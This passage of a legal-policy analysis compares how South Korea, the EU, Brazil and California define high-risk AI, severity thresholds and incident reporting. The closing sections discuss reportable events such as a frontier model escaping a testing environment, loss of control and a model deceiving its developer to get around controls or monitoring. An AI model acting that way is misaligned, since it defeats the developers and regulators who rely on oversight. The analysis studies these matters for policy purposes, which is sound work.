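Under Article 33, the company must make this assessment before offering the product. If it remains unsure, it can ask the science minister for confirmation through an online form, attaching an overview of the product and of its training data. The ministry can consult an expert committee, and generally has 30 days to reply, which it can extend once by another 30. A free support desk also gives advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact. 이 recommends that companies keep a written record even when they conclude that the category does not apply, since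 otherwise they cannot prove they made the assessment.

A company with a high-impact system must tell users that the service relies on AI. It also needs plans to manage risks and protect users, a way to explain the main criteria behind the system's results, and human supervision. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to 경향신문's newspaper report from the day the act took effect, *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is about 50 times as high.

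South Korea's list also determines which AI systems most of its law's obligations apply to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) contrasts this focus on high-impact AI with the EU's four tiers of risk, which range from prohibited to minimal. The Korean act has no prohibited tier. Kim Ha-na, who chairs a digital issues committee at the lawyers' group Minbyun, told 경향신문 that it should have one, and that the act also neglects the rights of people affected by AI systems.

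### What has happened since January 22, 2026

Two days before the act took effect, the ministry interpreted the definition very narrowly. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, told reporters that a system is high-impact only if it does a seriously risky task in a listed area and runs without human intervention. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reports his view that practically no existing system qualified. He named vehicles with level 4 automation, which drive themselves without a person ready to take over, as a possible candidate. He excluded tools that recommend hires or help screen loans if a person makes the final decision.

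The definition in Article 2 does not require full automation. The ministry reached its position by treating human involvement, one factor in assessing gravity, as almost decisive. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critique of the earlier draft decree, had already accused the government of delaying the law's consequences and minimizing its reach.

A lawyer gives companies more cautious advice. If staff simply adopt the AI's ranking, a human name on the approval form is weak evidence that the system lacks a serious effect. Suppose a company receives 800 applications and a recruiter reads only the 20 that the tool ranks highest. The recruiter decides on those 20, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 780. The tool is probably not high-impact under the ministry's description, but it probably is under the lawyer's.

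Companies have asked many questions about high-impact status but have seldom requested official confirmation. By late September, the support desk had received 461 online enquiries, of which 117 concerned high-impact status, second only to the 212 about transparency (조, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026). The ministry had received only about ten requests for confirmation (서울신문, *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과*, 2026). Incentives may explain part of the difference, since a company that requests confirmation risks being told it has extra duties, while one that relies on the ministry's public statements faces almost no chance of a fine during the grace period.

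At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out another gap in the act, which regulates businesses that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own system to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. Its customers might then never learn that a machine had assessed them, so they would not know they had something to challenge. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang said the act should rule out this reading, but did not claim that the reading was correct. Kang also thought it unclear whether the list covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Some companies are considering a voluntary "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may not meet the legal definition.

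Industry wants more explicit exclusions. The Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests in October, according to 조's *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*. They included exemptions for AI that predicts toxicity in cell and animal tests and AI that helps programmers develop medical devices. Both uses are close to listed areas, but an error would normally have to get past further testing before it hurt a patient.

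The ministry is revising its guidelines and collecting examples of harm to make the criteria more specific. It is aiming for January 2027, or the first half of 2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants the criteria in a statute or a binding decree instead, because people can reasonably disagree about what is "significant". That would give companies more certainty, but a ministry can correct a guideline faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

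A bill from Jeon Jong-deok and ten other legislators would add to the list AI that significantly affects decisions about job assignments, the allocation of tasks and personnel management, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A longer list would mean more work for a small staff. The National Information Society Agency, which helps run the system, has eight employees working on high-impact AI, and all of them have other duties, as 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*.

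The act's separate safety duty for large-scale advanced systems requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor accidents. According to 경향신문, the government introduced it in case highly advanced AI escapes human control. The duty is in Article 32 and the high-impact rules are in Articles 33 to 35, so a system can fall under both, as Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes. In January the government said that no model anywhere met the criteria. Training compute is only one of the criteria, so some models may still have used 10^26 operations or more.

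### Annex III of the EU AI Act

The EU act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need a third-party safety check under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. The second, under Article 6(2), is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight fields.

| Field in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognizing emotions |
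| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education and training | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Filtering applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
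| Migration and borders | Examining asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote |

Annex III is more specific than the Korean list because it lists particular uses within each field, which resolves several questions that Korean companies are asking. It covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, and it covers credit scoring except for systems that detect fraud. It already covers allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, which overlaps with what Jeon's bill would add in South Korea.

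The entry on voting shows that a list can cover collective harm as well as harm to individuals. A system designed to influence an election is high-risk even if it runs on a small model, but the act's rules on systemic risk apply only to threats that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including where it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The act ties this standard to four situations, and any one of them is enough:

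- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment, as when it flags a teacher's unusually harsh marks.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents that an official will read.

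None of the four requires an estimate of harm. Each describes a minor role for the AI, and the drafters evidently expected a system in such a role to do little damage. This is usually reasonable, but a preparatory task such as translating an asylum file could have grave consequences if an error misled the official about whether the applicant had been tortured.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or performance at work. Many of the most sensitive listed uses, such as credit scoring, involve profiling, so there is no need to argue about how much the system influences decisions. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show the document to the authorities on request.

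### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties for Annex III systems will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

Under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus clarified, the rules generally apply to a system that was on sale before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this a grace period. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a competitor launching the same tool a month later would face. Public authorities get a fixed transition period instead.

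The Omnibus also added a severity condition to the product route. Under its narrower definition of a "safety component", an AI function that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically make a product high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. The definition could exclude AI that predicts which floors a lift will be needed on, but not AI that controls the lift's brakes. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the change as a way to prevent overclassification. It adds that machinery now falls under its own sector's safety law rather than directly under the act's high-risk provisions.

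The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification under Article 6 at about the same time as the final Omnibus text, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The act had given it until February 2, 2026, to issue the guidelines. The postponement gives companies a chance to read the final version before the duties begin.

From December 2, 2026, the act's prohibited tier also includes systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The legislature considered these uses so harmful that it banned them instead of letting providers weigh the risk.

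### Brazil's bill

The Brazilian Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on December 10, 2024, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Like the EU act, the bill prohibits a category of systems, which it calls excessive risk. The Senate text bans autonomous weapons and systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans systems that induce people to behave in ways that damage their health, safety or rights, and those that help create child sexual abuse material. Public authorities may not rank citizens with universal social scores that illegitimately or disproportionately restrict their access to services. The text also prohibits real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for law enforcement and justice.

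Many entries in Article 14's high-risk list resemble those in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, essential services, the justice system and border control. The list also includes autonomous vehicles in public spaces and AI that assists medical diagnosis, which the EU act mostly covers through its product rules.

Brazil's bill includes tests of severity or influence in some of its entries. An autonomous vehicle is high-risk only when its use may create a relevant risk to people's physical integrity. A system used in student admissions is high-risk only when it is a determining factor in the decision. Each field can therefore have a suitable test, whereas Korea's test of significant effect has to cover both nuclear plants and primary schools. But companies and courts also have more phrases to interpret, and the bill sets no numeric threshold for a "relevant"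 risk.

A general exclusion resembles Article 6(3). A use is not high-risk if the system is an intermediate technology that does not influence the result, or if it performs a narrow procedural task.

The bill assigns the SIA, a national system of AI regulators, to refine the list and identify new high-risk uses. The regulators would consider the probability and gravity of harm using criteria such as the number of people affected, the duration and frequency of use, the effect on vulnerable groups, discriminatory bias and whether the damage is reversible. Diver dismissed factors of this kind as laundry lists, but here an agency would use them to decide on a whole category of uses. Once the agency published its decision, a hospital or a bank could look up the new entry without weighing the factors itself.

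Brazil's Senate text uses "systemic risk" to mean possible adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. This definition has little in common with the European one, because it does not require the risk to come from the most advanced models or to affect a market. An older chatbot with millions of users could therefore pose systemic risk in Brazil even if dozens of better models existed. The developer of a general-purpose generative system would have to look for such risks in a preliminary assessment.

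The bill is not yet law. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and a special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) called for a report by November 25 and a committee decision by the end of December. On December 10, a coalition of civil society groups was still asking the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to release his text (Transparência Brasil, *Open letter*, 2025). In May 2026, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda together with a government bill to create the SIA. It was still in committee in early November. The list may still change, and if the deputies amend the bill, it will have to go back to the Senate.

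### A hiring tool under the three laws

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, gives each applicant a score and shows the employer a ranking. A person at the employer decides whom to interview.

| | South Korea | European Union | Brazil (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hiring on the list? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What could exempt the tool? | A person makes the final decision, on the ministry's reading | Nothing, because the tool profiles applicants | Having no influence on the result |
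| Classification | Disputed | High-risk | High-risk |
| Start of the duties | January 22, 2026, with most fines deferred | December 2, 2027 | None, because the bill has not passed |

All three lists cover hiring, but the outcome differs in South Korea because its law treats the human decision-maker differently. EU law disregards the recruiter's final say if the tool profiles applicants. The Brazilian exclusion probably does not help the seller either, because employers buy a ranking to guide their decisions. In South Korea, the recruiter's role may determine the outcome, but regulators would have to observe recruiters at work to learn how often they depart from the ranking.

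The difference grows if the employer builds the tool itself. In South Korea, the employer could use Kang's argument to claim that it provides jobs, not AI. The EU act rules out this argument by treating a company that develops a system for its own use as a provider. Brazil's bill covers anyone who uses a system in their own name or for their own benefit.

If the software company removes the ranking and leaves only a spelling checker, the tool no longer falls in the strict category under any of the three laws. The number of applicants matters much less. The EU treats a ranking tool that an employer uses for 30 vacancies a year as high-risk, just like one that processes 30 million applications, although the second could shut a whole group of people out of an industry.

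### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Governor Newsom argued for considering the field of use when he vetoed SB 1047, the bill with the "critical harm" thresholds. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

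Domain lists answer both complaints because they assign duties by how a system is used rather than by the size of its model. A developer can use a huge model to suggest recipes without taking on high-risk duties for that service. The lending rules still apply to a bank that scores its customers with a formula simple enough to run on a laptop. Most listed harms come from ordinary software that makes or shapes decisions about people, so a model's size is a poor guide to the damage it can do.

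Lists also let companies classify a system early. A company knows it is building a hiring tool before it writes any code, whereas the developer of a frontier model has to test the model and imagine how attackers might use it. A short list can still be unclear, as the questions about insurance in South Korea show, but drafters can remove much of this uncertainty by naming particular uses, as Annex III does. And a list can assign duties to the organization that controls the setting, such as a hospital, which knows its patients and emergency procedures far better than the model's developer does.

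The argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have no fixed setting. One model may write a birthday poem, rank job applicants and explain a chemical reaction, and its developer cannot know during training which of these people will want. If the law applies only once someone puts the model to a listed use, the developer may already have released it to millions of users.

One solution is to place the duty on whoever chooses the listed use. The Federation of Korean Industries proposes this for companies that turn an ordinary business tool into a high-impact one, and notes that the EU act already does something similar. CCIA (2025), the US technology lobby that also campaigns on state AI laws, asked the Korean ministry to do the same in its comments on the draft decree. These groups have an interest in moving duties away from developers, but the proposal is sensible where the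 new user is a bank or an employer, because a regulator can identify such a company and the company can change how it uses the model.

The solution fails when the new user is a criminal. Someone who wants a model's help to make a nerve agent will not review the use in advance or appoint a human supervisor, and none of the three lists covers illicit chemistry. SB 1047 was mainly about dangers of this kind. They depend on what the model can do and who can get access to it, and only the developer can act on both before release. The EU and South Korea leave such dangers to their separate duties for the most capable models.

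The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, does not believe that the governor rejected the bill because it was too narrow, and suspects political calculation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still selects models by their training compute and gives high-risk settings no more weight in its definition of catastrophic risk than SB 1047 did. But SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so the burden on developers may have mattered more to him than the settings where models are used.

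## Clauses for other harms of comparable severity

Any list of specific dangers leaves out disasters that its drafters did not think of. SB 1047's definition of critical harm named weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, then added "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity" to cover what the list missed. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the meaning of "comparable" could have determined whether a product reached the market. No court has interpreted the clause, because Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

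### The clause during 2024

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on February 7, included a clause on "other threats" of comparable severity. The amended text of April 16 kept those words. By a hearing on June 18, the phrase had become "other grave harms", and the markup in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows "harms" replacing "threats". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four more amended drafts after that hearing, but the final bill kept the June wording.

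Adding "grave" changed little because the clause already required comparable severity, and replacing "threats" with "harms" mainly corrected the grammar of the earlier drafts, which compared threats with harms.

Amendments to the rest of the definition affected the clause more. The February version counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee thought this test excluded too much. Its example was a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could have stabbed people without the robot. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information. This also broadened the open clause, because the old test had applied to all four categories.

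Wiener's August amendments narrowed it again by requiring that the developer's own conduct cause or materially enable the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is sympathetic to the bill, predicted that judges would ask whether a malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway.

### How a court would read "comparable"

When a general phrase follows a list, courts often interpret it as covering only things similar to the listed items, a canon called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the US Supreme Court applied it to an exemption from the federal arbitration statute for seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. The court limited the phrase to transport workers because seamen and railroad employees both work in transport, even though the literal wording could have included a salesman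 at an electronics shop. California's Civil Code has a similar maxim.

The canon works well only if the listed items clearly have something in common. The items in SB 1047 all cause large losses, but most also involve an attack or a crime. A judge who treated an attack or crime as essential would exclude accidents, however destructive.

In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the justices disagreed about whether a catch-all clause covers only crimes similar in kind to its listed examples or any crime with a similar degree of risk. A federal statute imposed longer sentences for illegal gun possession on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. It listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, along with any crime that "otherwise" presented "a serious potential risk" of physical injury. Larry Begay's earlier convictions were for drunk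 driving. The majority accepted that drunk driving is dangerous but held that the clause covered only crimes similar to the examples in both kind and degree of risk. It excluded drunk driving because that crime does not typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but would have applied the clause to any crime at least as risky as the least dangerous one on the list, whether or not it was similar in kind.

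SB 1047's wording favours Scalia's approach. The gun statute did not specify how a crime had to resemble the examples, while SB 1047 required comparable severity, which suggests comparing the amount of harm. The bill limited the kind of harm separately, with the words "public safety and security". A California court would not have to follow *Begay* when interpreting a state statute, but a developer could still use the majority's reasoning to argue that the clause covered only attacks and crimes.

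The word "comparable" could also have weakened the bill's figures. A cyberattack on a port that caused $450 million in damage would fall short of the $500 million threshold, but the clause might still have covered it because $450 million is comparable to $500 million. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would make the threshold almost pointless. The word "other" also suggests that the clause was for different types of harm, not smaller versions of the listed ones.

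The radiological device that closes a port but injures few people is a harder case, because the weapons category counted only mass casualties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, asked the bill's author to count property damage from such weapons as well. The legislature later added mass casualties to the other two categories but never added monetary damage to this one. A developer could argue that the legislature considered and rejected the change, so a court should not make it through the open clause. This argument is only moderately persuasive, because legislators ignore suggestions for many reasons, and they may have thought the open clause already covered the problem.

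### A blackout and an election

Suppose a power company uses a frontier model to manage a regional grid. The model mispredicts demand and overloads several large transformers, which take months to replace. Three million people lack reliable power for five weeks. The weather is mild, so only 14 people die, but the damage comes to $6 billion.

The blackout would probably have qualified under the open clause, although the listed categories probably do not cover it. Nobody attacked the grid, and a human operator who made the same honest mistake would not have committed a crime. The harm is more than large enough for the open clause, because the damage is 12 times the bill's threshold and two of the three listed categories accepted monetary damage in place of casualties. The failure also clearly affects public safety. The developer's best defence would be that an accident is a different kind of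 harm from an attack or a crime. But the third category included crimes of gross negligence, which do not require intent to hurt people, so the list was not limited to deliberate harm.

Suppose that a political operative uses a model's precise instructions to wipe the voter registration records of 12 counties just before an election. Repairs cost $30 million, nobody is hurt, and 400,000 people cannot vote.

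This resembles the listed harms much more closely in one respect, because it is a cyberattack, but its severity is hard to establish. Repairs would cost far less than $500 million, and SB 1047 provides no way to convert lost votes into casualties or dollars. A judge could hold that the failure of an election is as serious as mass casualties, but the text offers no guidance for that judgment. The harm may also be of the wrong kind. SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure by its importance to physical security, economic security, public health or safety, and did not mention government or elections. A court that read "public safety and security" in the same way would exclude the attack. The clause would probably have covered casualties or financial damage caused in an unlisted way, but not a loss that cannot be measured in casualties or dollars.

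### Whether the clause was too vague

Under the US Constitution's due process guarantee, a law is void for vagueness if it fails to give people fair notice of what it covers or leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the gun statute's open clause on this basis. The government had wanted to use the clause to count Samuel Johnson's earlier possession of a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony, which would help expose him to a 15-year minimum sentence. The Court had already interpreted the clause in four cases without settling its meaning.

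The court found that two main problems together made the clause too unpredictable, though either one alone might not have invalidated it. Judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined "ordinary" version of a crime instead of examining what the defendant had done. They also could not tell how much risk the clause required, because the listed crimes varied so much in danger.

The first reason applies poorly to SB 1047 after a disaster, because a court would be examining a real blackout and its losses. The *Johnson* majority said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. The reason applies better before a release, when a developer has to imagine what people might do with its model, although the developer can at least test that model.

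*Johnson*'s second reason is more of a problem for SB 1047. The bill gave a figure for financial losses, which the gun statute lacked. But for all other harms, the developer had only the undefined phrase "mass casualties" and no method for comparing casualties with a lost election or a ruined aquifer.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, because mistakes have less severe consequences. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), about an Illinois village that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. A shop called The Flipside objected that it could not tell which pipes and clips this covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, explaining that economic regulation faces a less strict test because businesses can be expected to consult the law before acting and may be able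 to ask the authorities what it means.

Most of this favours SB 1047. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company with that budget can pay for legal advice. The final bill had no criminal penalties, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, but in the April version a developer that claimed an exemption had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury, and the exemption required it to rule out all four categories of harm, including the open one. That version would have faced a stronger vagueness objection, though it might still have survived, because a deliberate lie is easier to identify than a wrong guess about "comparable severity". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also lists new limits on civil penalties, under which most fines required actual harm or an imminent threat.

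The penalties under SB 1047, however, could be much larger than the $500 maximum fine under the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates*. A first violation could cost 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or $30 million for a model trained with $300 million of computing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), doubted that courts should apply a more lenient vagueness test to civil laws, since civil penalties can be harsher than many criminal ones. If more judges adopted his view, *Hoffman Estates* would offer a clause like this less protection from a vagueness challenge.

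Free speech is another reason for caution, because under *Hoffman Estates* a stricter test should apply when a law threatens constitutionally protected rights. A case about a power grid would not normally raise this issue, but one about political images or text would. The state would therefore probably have defeated a challenge to the clause as a whole, but could still have faced one if it applied the clause to a model's political output.

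### What supporters and critics said about it

The participants paid the clause little attention. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted the bill to cover more harms, asked the bill's author to remove the $500 million threshold, arguing that developers could hardly assess such a figure in early testing. The part of its letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes does not mention that the fourth category might already cover some of the missing harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to mitigate "every conceivable harm", but the clause covered only harms comparable to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The committee called some of the bill's language "arguably overly vague", but it was referring to the guidance developers had to follow and the repeated use of "reasonable".

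The blogger Zvi supported the bill in *Guide to SB 1047* and quoted the clause in full. He summarized the definition as mass casualties from weapons or incidents "as bad or worse than" $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. That reading treats "comparable" as a minimum, much as Scalia's approach would. A shorter summary in the same guide omits the clause.

The most direct dispute was in the comments on Zvi's guide. A critic imagined Newsom seeing a misleading image on X and asking the attorney general to shut down Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a threat to democracy. Someone replied that the bill dealt only with catastrophic harm. The critic answered that a court could easily stretch "other grave harms to public safety and security" to cover the image, and the other side replied that the California Supreme Court would follow the text. The critic then predicted that the state's new board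 would issue guidance on misinformation, which would discourage companies from allowing lawful speech. The other side pointed out that non-binding guidance is a much weaker threat than liability.

The reply about the courts is more convincing. If wiping the voter rolls of 12 counties would probably fall outside the clause, one misleading image certainly should. But the critic was right that companies do not wait for the supreme court to rule. A developer might change its model after a letter from the attorney general to avoid a lawsuit, and "comparable severity" would give an official more grounds to send that letter than a closed list would.

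### Why later bills left it out

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have no comparable-severity clause. The drafters in New York and Congress probably omitted one because they largely copied California's definition. California's reasons for omitting one are less clear.

SB 53 likely omits the open clause partly because its supporters presented it as a narrower law after the veto of SB 1047. Such a clause is an obvious cut for a narrower bill, because nobody can say in advance how many harms it will cover.

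SB 53's broad pathway for models that evade control is a partial substitute, because it can cover some disasters the drafters did not foresee. If the grid model had ignored an operator's command to stop, the blackout might have met this condition, though it would still have had to pass one of the act's numeric thresholds. The model in the example, however, followed its instructions and made a mistake.

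California removed the clause from SB 53 even though it would have been less risky there than in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a company that misread "comparable severity" could have released a model illegally, while under SB 53 the mistake would usually have led to an unnecessary assessment or report. The removal may have been part of a political bargain, or the drafters may not have considered the clause separately.

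### Other ways to leave a definition open

Other jurisdictions also leave room for unlisted dangers, but they give the decision to somebody other than a court.

| Provision | Who decides what to add | When | Limit on additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, fourth category | A court, after the developer has made its own judgment | In a lawsuit | Comparable severity; public safety and security |
| South Korea, "other areas" | The government, by presidential decree | Before the duties apply | Significant effect on life, safety or basic rights |
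| EU AI Act, Article 7 | The European Commission, by delegated act | Before the duties apply | Fields already in Annex III; equal or greater risk |
| EU code of practice | Each signatory, subject to review by the AI Office | During its risk assessment | Characteristics of systemic risk |

South Korea's method gives companies the best notice. If the government decided that AI used to manage dams was dangerous enough, it would issue a decree that operators could read before their duties began. The Korean constitution also requires statutes to define the scope of what they leave to presidential decrees, which limits the government's power to add areas. The drawback is delay, since a dam could fail before officials finished drafting the decree.

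Article 7 of the EU act is the closest equivalent to SB 1047's clause. It allows the Commission to add a use to the high-risk list only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing fields and its risk is equal to or greater than that of the uses already listed. This amounts to the *Begay* majority's test of both kind and degree, but the Commission applies it once and publishes the result, so a company does not have to predict how a judge will compare two very different harms. The power is less useful against something wholly new, because the EU legislature would have to amend the act to cover a use outside the existing fields.

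The Code of Practice relies on companies to look for further systemic risks themselves. This can be faster than a decree, because a developer may discover a dangerous ability in its own model months before any official hears of it, and it can work before anyone has been hurt. But a developer that finds a new risk has an incentive to conclude that it is not systemic, because the developer, unlike a Korean ministry or the Commission, would bear the burden of classifying it as systemic.

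SB 1047's clause had an advantage over the Korean and European lists because it could apply to an unforeseen disaster without a new government decision. The bill could also have given developers better notice of which harms counted. Its final version required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold for covered models each year, but gave the agency no similar power over the definition of critical harm. With that power, the agency could have added "grid failures that leave a million people without electricity for a week" after a near miss, giving developers a figure to test their plans against.

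## Severity before and after harm occurs

An agency can learn from a near miss only if somebody reports it, and a high severity threshold can prevent that. A threshold of 50 deaths can work for risk assessments, because the developer counts deaths that might happen. But a duty to report incidents depends on what has already happened, so the same threshold would cover only disasters that the authorities already knew about from the news. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) raises this objection to the American state laws.

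Near misses are also much more common than disasters. Suppose that one in every 200 escapes from a testing environment ends in a catastrophe (an invented figure). If developers have to report only catastrophes, the agency will receive its first report after an average of 199 harmless escapes. If they have to report every escape, the agency could learn from the earlier ones that the test environments are unsafe. This is why aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions.

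In 2024, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defined an "AI incident" as an event that leads to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. It defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so most near misses are hazards.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer must report four kinds of event:

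- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

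Theft of model weights and loss of control require an injury to at least one person. The injury need not be serious, so a broken finger could be enough. The second kind requires harm above the act's catastrophic thresholds. Deception does not require any harm.

Large financial losses can fall outside these categories. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law specifies. But the developer would have to report a loss of control in which a frontier model operating a delivery robot bruised one pedestrian.

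The injury condition is hardest to defend for stolen model weights. If a developer notices a theft the day after it happens, the state could warn likely targets or bring in the police, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft to the state until it has injured someone.

The act's emergency rule does not solve this problem. A developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. Even if the thieves announced an imminent attack on a hospital, the 24-hour rule would not apply until their use of the model had caused an injury. The act would not require the developer to give a warning before then, although other laws might, and most companies would surely give one anyway.

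Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will mostly learn about them from anonymized annual summaries, which start in January 2027.

### How the definition narrowed between July and September 2025

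The injury conditions were added late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, describes a broader definition. Under that definition, unauthorized access to a model's weights was reportable by itself. Loss of control counted if it caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". Deception counted even if it did not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

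By September the bill covered stolen weights only if an injury resulted, no longer counted property damage from loss of control, and included the increased-risk test for deception. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists concessions to opponents, including limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That is accurate for stolen weights and loss of control. Deception still requires no harm, although the new test makes it harder to establish.

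Opponents had some reason to object to the July wording, which set no minimum for property damage. A shopping assistant that ignored a cancellation and bought a duplicate item could arguably have caused a critical safety incident. The legislature could have set a minimum loss, such as $100,000, but instead it excluded property damage caused by loss of control unless the damage was catastrophic.

The reporting duty became broader in one respect. In July the committee proposed a revenue minimum for the whole bill, but the enacted law requires every frontier developer to report incidents.

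### Increased risk without injury

SB 1047 had no injury condition. A developer would have had to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by one of four means:

- the model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
- theft, unauthorized access to or escape of the model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

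The word "increases" fits a theft well, because a criminal who has the model's weights makes a disaster more likely. It fits a harmless escape less well, because once the developer has switched the model off, the danger may be no greater than it was before the escape, and the main change is that people now know about it. New York's original RAISE Act avoided this problem by covering incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk. SB 53's "demonstrates" has a similar effect, but only for deception.

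The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even accidental access by an employee, and any "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Deception would still be reportable only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

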